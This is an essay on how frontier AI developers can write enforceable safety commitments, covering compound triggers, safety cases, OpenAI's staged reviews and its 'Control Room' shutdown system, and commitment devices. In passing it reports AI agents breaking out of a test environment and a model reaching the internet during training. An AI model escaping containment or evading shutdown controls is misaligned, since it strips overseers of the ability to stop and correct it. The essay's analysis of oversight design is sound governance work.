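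Competition law is a serious obstacle. Felstead (2025) warns in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter companies from cooperating even when the benefits are demonstrable. TechSpot reports that Sam Altman's support for a slowdown proposed by Anthropic's chief executive has already helped prompt an antitrust lawsuit.

An agreement to warn each other about a new method of stealing model weights should carry less antitrust risk than an agreement to delay products, which looks like competitors restricting supply. Felstead also discusses joint testing and pooled resources, which could ease the shortage of outside specialists when several companies cross a threshold at the same time.

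A government could exempt certain safety agreements from competition law and check that the companies keep them. OpenAI favours combining collective action by developers with government measures that make monitoring and coordination easier. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* reports that the company has suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other tests to judge when a model has reached a shared threshold.

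### Should a commitment need two conditions?

A compound trigger depends on more than one condition, and whether the framework joins the conditions with "and" or "or" matters a great deal. Suppose a company watches for two warning signs. Each appears in 90 percent of real emergencies and in 10 percent of quiet periods, independently of the other.

| The company acts on | Real emergencies it catches | Quiet periods with a false alarm |
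|---|---|---|
| One sign alone | 90% | 10% |
| Both signs together | 81% | 1% |
| Either sign | 99% | 19% |

Economists have examined this choice for contingent convertible bonds, which turn into shares when a bank is in trouble. Suppose a bank has $100 in assets and owes $92 to depositors and $4 to bondholders, which leaves $4 of its owners' money to absorb losses. If the bank loses $3, only $1 is left. If the bonds then become shares, the bank no longer owes the $4, and it can absorb $5 in further losses.

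In 2009 the Squam Lake Working Group, a group of American economists, proposed that such bonds should convert only if a regulator had declared a crisis in the whole financial system and the bank itself had broken agreed financial limits. The bonds would then not rescue a badly run bank in calm times or convert at a sound bank during a crisis. But regulators may hesitate to declare a crisis for fear of starting a panic. The economist Robert McDonald suggested basing both conditions on share prices instead, one on the bank's and the other on the financial industry's.

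Anthropic's duties to delay resemble these bonds because they apply only when there is a highly capable model and certain facts about rivals hold. The important difference arises when only one condition is met. A bank that fails in calm times goes through bankruptcy, an established procedure, while a developer with a dangerous model and an unclear competitive position has only its own judgement to go on.

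Precise triggers can also miss a crisis. Credit Suisse had sold a related kind of bond that would lose all its value if the bank's capital ratio fell below a set level. When customers rushed to withdraw their money in March 2023, the bank's last reported ratio was about 14 percent, twice the highest trigger level. The Swiss regulator wiped out about 16 billion francs of the bonds anyway, relying on the government's emergency support for the bank. In October 2025 a Swiss court ruled that the write-off had no legal basis. A capability score could similarly stay below its trigger while the danger came from a theft.

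In 2009, the World Health Organization (WHO) based its pandemic alerts on how far a virus had spread, although the right response also depended on how severe it was. The highest alert, phase 6, required sustained outbreaks in at least two regions of the world. Swine flu met that test, and the WHO declared phase 6 on 11 June, with nearly 30,000 confirmed cases in 74 countries. The WHO's director-general called the pandemic moderate, but the declaration activated vaccine contracts that Britain and other countries had signed with a deadlier disease in mind.

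An independent review in 2011 recommended simpler phases and better measures of severity. Still, waiting to learn how severe a new virus was would have delayed vaccine production, which takes months. A sensible compromise is to start preparing when either condition is met and use the other to decide how far to go. An AI developer could stop widening access to a model if its tests show warning signs or thieves break in. If both happen, it could also call in the national authorities, so that the compound trigger adds a duty without removing any.

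### Safety cases instead of fixed lists

A safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, could replace much of this rule-writing. Reviewers assume the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes an illustrative case that has to show that a model's chance of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths is below one in ten million per year.

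The case is valid only under the conditions it specifies. The same illustration allows for a year of expected improvement in prompting and in the software around the model, plus a limited amount of extra training. Once these allowances run out, the developer must prepare a new case.

Both allowances concern capability, but a developer could add assumptions about the other kinds of change. It could state that nobody outside the company has the weights, that no rival's release has changed the threat, and that the law permits the monitoring it relies on. If the case were suspended whenever any assumption failed, one rule would cover all 15 states in which at least one of the four events has happened. The developer would stop relying on the old argument and fall back to its default. It would still need other rules for whom to warn.

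Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that some critics think safety cases can give false assurance because adequate ones are so hard to write and review. There is also little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners consider them effective.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without enough of the method behind it. In other industries, engineers start the safety case when they start the design and maintain it until they retire the system. Many AI safety cases focus on release, and rest on the developer's failure to find dangerous behaviour in its tests. An aircraft engine is safe because of choices its engineers made throughout its development, and the tests are only one part of the argument. A badly made safety case becomes "paper safety", a document that confirms a decision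 the company has already made.

This criticism applies especially to joint events, which may begin long before release. A case about customers wouldn't have covered the agents that broke out of OpenAI's test environment in July.

### OpenAI's new system

OpenAI moved towards safety cases for training after its September incident. On 28 September, it wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", since AI models are harder to reason about than aircraft or nuclear plants.

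卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the guidelines, which OpenAI was then putting into practice:

- A member of another team writes a "dissent report" that looks for holes in the argument, and the training team must respond.
- Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, review the case. Any one of them can veto the run.
- If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically.
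- If a new problem might invalidate the case, the company activates a plan to pause every affected run.

The dissent report is a good defence against paper safety, as long as its author doesn't suffer for writing it. The automatic pause covers only unacknowledged alerts, so it wouldn't have stopped the agent in the September incident, when someone did acknowledge the alert.

OpenAI went further on 18 November by requiring models to pass a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before entering each new stage, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

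| Stage | How people use the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Training and tests in isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring |
| Staff use | Everyday work, with access to the internet, internal messages and source code | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| Release | Wide use by the public and organisations | Alignment, classifiers and investigations of misuse |

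The review before staff use is valuable because a model gains a lot of access at that point, well before customers see it. During research, the system now automatically stops a job if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. This would have covered the September incident if the shutdown had worked.

OpenAI built a separate system, Control Room, to make shutdowns more reliable. OpenAI's *Control Room* explains that the system connects all the research work in which models produce output and halts that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It does this in the infrastructure that runs the models, as 日本時事新聞 reports, so it doesn't depend on each researcher having written a working stop function. If Control Room fails, the models stop.

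Stopping after a failure is the right default when an agent is escaping, but it could do harm in a joint event. If a breach disabled Control Room while staff were using a model to look for flaws that thieves might exploit, that search would stop too. The 35 seconds also start only once a person or an automatic rule has decided to act.

### What happens when an assumption fails?

OpenAI's arrangements would reopen only some arguments. If a vulnerability is discovered during training, every run that depends on the affected protection should pause. A safeguard that stops working after release should prompt a review under the Preparedness Framework.

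A rival's release, a theft of an older model or a change in the law is harder to cover, because the November reviews take place when a model moves to a new stage, and a released model has no further stage to move to. Suppose OpenAI released a model in January on the assumption that its monitoring could keep customers' data for 30 days, and in April a court cut that to one day. The monitoring software would work exactly as before, but investigators could no longer connect suspicious requests made a week apart. Someone would have to notice that the ruling had weakened the technical argument for releasing the model.

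The practical solution is to give every important assumption an owner and an expiry date. For example, a lawyer could be responsible for confirming the assumption about customer data each month, and the case would lapse if nobody confirmed it. This takes staff time even in months when nothing changes, and a long case might have hundreds of assumptions, so the company would have to choose the ones the case depends on most.

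### Rules that people will be tempted to break

Simple rules are easy for outsiders to check and hard for managers to evade. Discretion lets a company respond to surprises, but also lets it back out of promises that become expensive to keep. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), by the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott, explains why the temptation to back out is so persistent.

One of their examples is a flood plain where it would be best if nobody built houses. A government can announce that it will never build dams to protect the area, but once people live there, protecting them becomes the sensible choice. People who foresee this will build, and the government ends up paying for dams it never wanted, even though it chose reasonably at every step.

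A safety promise can fail in the same way. Before training, a developer benefits from promising to halt a dangerous model, because its engineers then have a reason to finish the safeguards early. Once the model exists, the developer has already paid for the training and could start earning revenue, so halting looks much worse. If the engineers expect the developer to break its promise, they have less reason to hurry, and the safeguards are more likely to be late.

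Kydland and Prescott recommended simple rules that make any deviation obvious, and institutions that make the rules slow to change except in emergencies. They suggested that Congress could pass economic rules that took effect only after two years. A developer could adopt a milder version, with improvements to a framework applying immediately and weaker terms only after 90 days. The emergency exception needs care, because a company will claim an emergency during a joint event.

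In *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* (2025), Michael Dickens proposes that people honour the commitments they would have made several years ago. Someone asked in 2020 might well have said that a developer should stop if its AI broke out of a test and attacked another company. This approach guards against getting used to each new danger. However, nobody can know exactly what a company would have promised, and some of those promises would have been mistaken because people knew less about these systems then. The idea works better as a test of whether a company would have accepted an amendment before it knew which of its models would benefit.

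A company can deliver less than it promised, even when the promise is recent. On 12 September, Altman pledged that OpenAI would have independent evaluators with the same access as employees. In November, the company signed agreements with four outside assessors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the pledge. OpenAI said they met a different commitment, the White House Accord, which Mowshowitz finds plausible.

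Outsiders can make it harder for a company to back out of its commitments. The attorneys general of California and Delaware secured 20 concessions from OpenAI when they allowed it to restructure, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026). The most important, in the group's view, requires directors to consider only the company's mission when they make safety and security decisions. OpenAI can't drop that concession as easily as a line in its own framework. But the concession limits only the reasons directors may act on, so they keep plenty of discretion over what to do in a joint event.

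### One commitment, rewritten

OpenAI promises not to deploy a model at the High level until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. For a model that might help novices make biological weapons, a developer could replace that promise with nine clauses. The numbers in those clauses are illustrative.

1. This commitment applies as soon as tests suggest that a model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon. It stops applying only if further tests rule this out.
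2. Until reviewers accept a safety case, the company will not release the model, give more people access to it or train it further. If staff or customers already use it, the company will block its help with biology within 24 hours or withdraw it.
3. The safety case must list its assumptions, including that nobody outside the company has the weights and that nobody has tampered with the tests. If an assumption fails, or the company can't confirm it within 48 hours of a serious doubt, clause 2 applies again.
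4. Within 24 hours of finding that someone has probably copied the weights, the company will tell the health and security authorities which version is missing and what it knows about that version's abilities. It will keep one sealed copy offline, for use by up to ten named investigators and reviewers.
5. If two duties conflict, the company will follow the one that gives fewer people access to the model, except for the sealed copy. It will not relax a safeguard because of a rival while any response under this commitment is unfinished.
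6. The head of safety or either of two named deputies can halt work on the model at once. Restarting it requires the heads of safety and security and a committee of the board.
7. The company will keep twelve trained reviewers, and the computing power they need, available within a day. Twice a year it will rehearse two emergencies at the same time.
8. The company will obey binding legal orders, and will tell the authority concerned if an order removes a protection. Informal requests change nothing.
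9. A change that weakens this commitment takes effect 90 days after the company publishes it, and never during an unfinished response.

Suppose staff are using a new model that the company hasn't released, and five things happen in two weeks.

| Day | Event | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tests suggest that the model could guide a novice | Stop training, block help with biology by day 2, and assign six reviewers |
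| 3 | Security staff find that an intruder copied an earlier version | Warn the authorities by day 4, and assign the other six reviewers to test the sealed copy |
| 5 | A rival releases a similar model with weak safeguards | Keep its own safeguards and continue to hold the model back |
| 8 | A ministry asks for a working copy to study | Decline, and offer its test results |
| 12 | The ministry issues a binding order for the copy | Comply, and explain that more people will now be able to steal the weights |

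Two informed readers should agree about nearly every entry, so the response is definite. It is also feasible, partly because under clause 5 nobody has to spend a week comparing the company's safeguards with the rival's when the comparison couldn't change the decision. However, if a jailbreak defeated the safeguards on one of the company's older products on day 9, the company would need six more reviewers and have none available.

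Whether the response protects people depends on the event. The warning on day 4 gives laboratories and hospitals time to prepare. Holding the model back avoids adding to the danger but does little about the rival's product. The company could also lose customers for months under a restriction with no end date.

By then its executives would badly want to change clause 9. Even if California law bound the company to the commitment, paying the fine for ignoring it might cost less than waiting.
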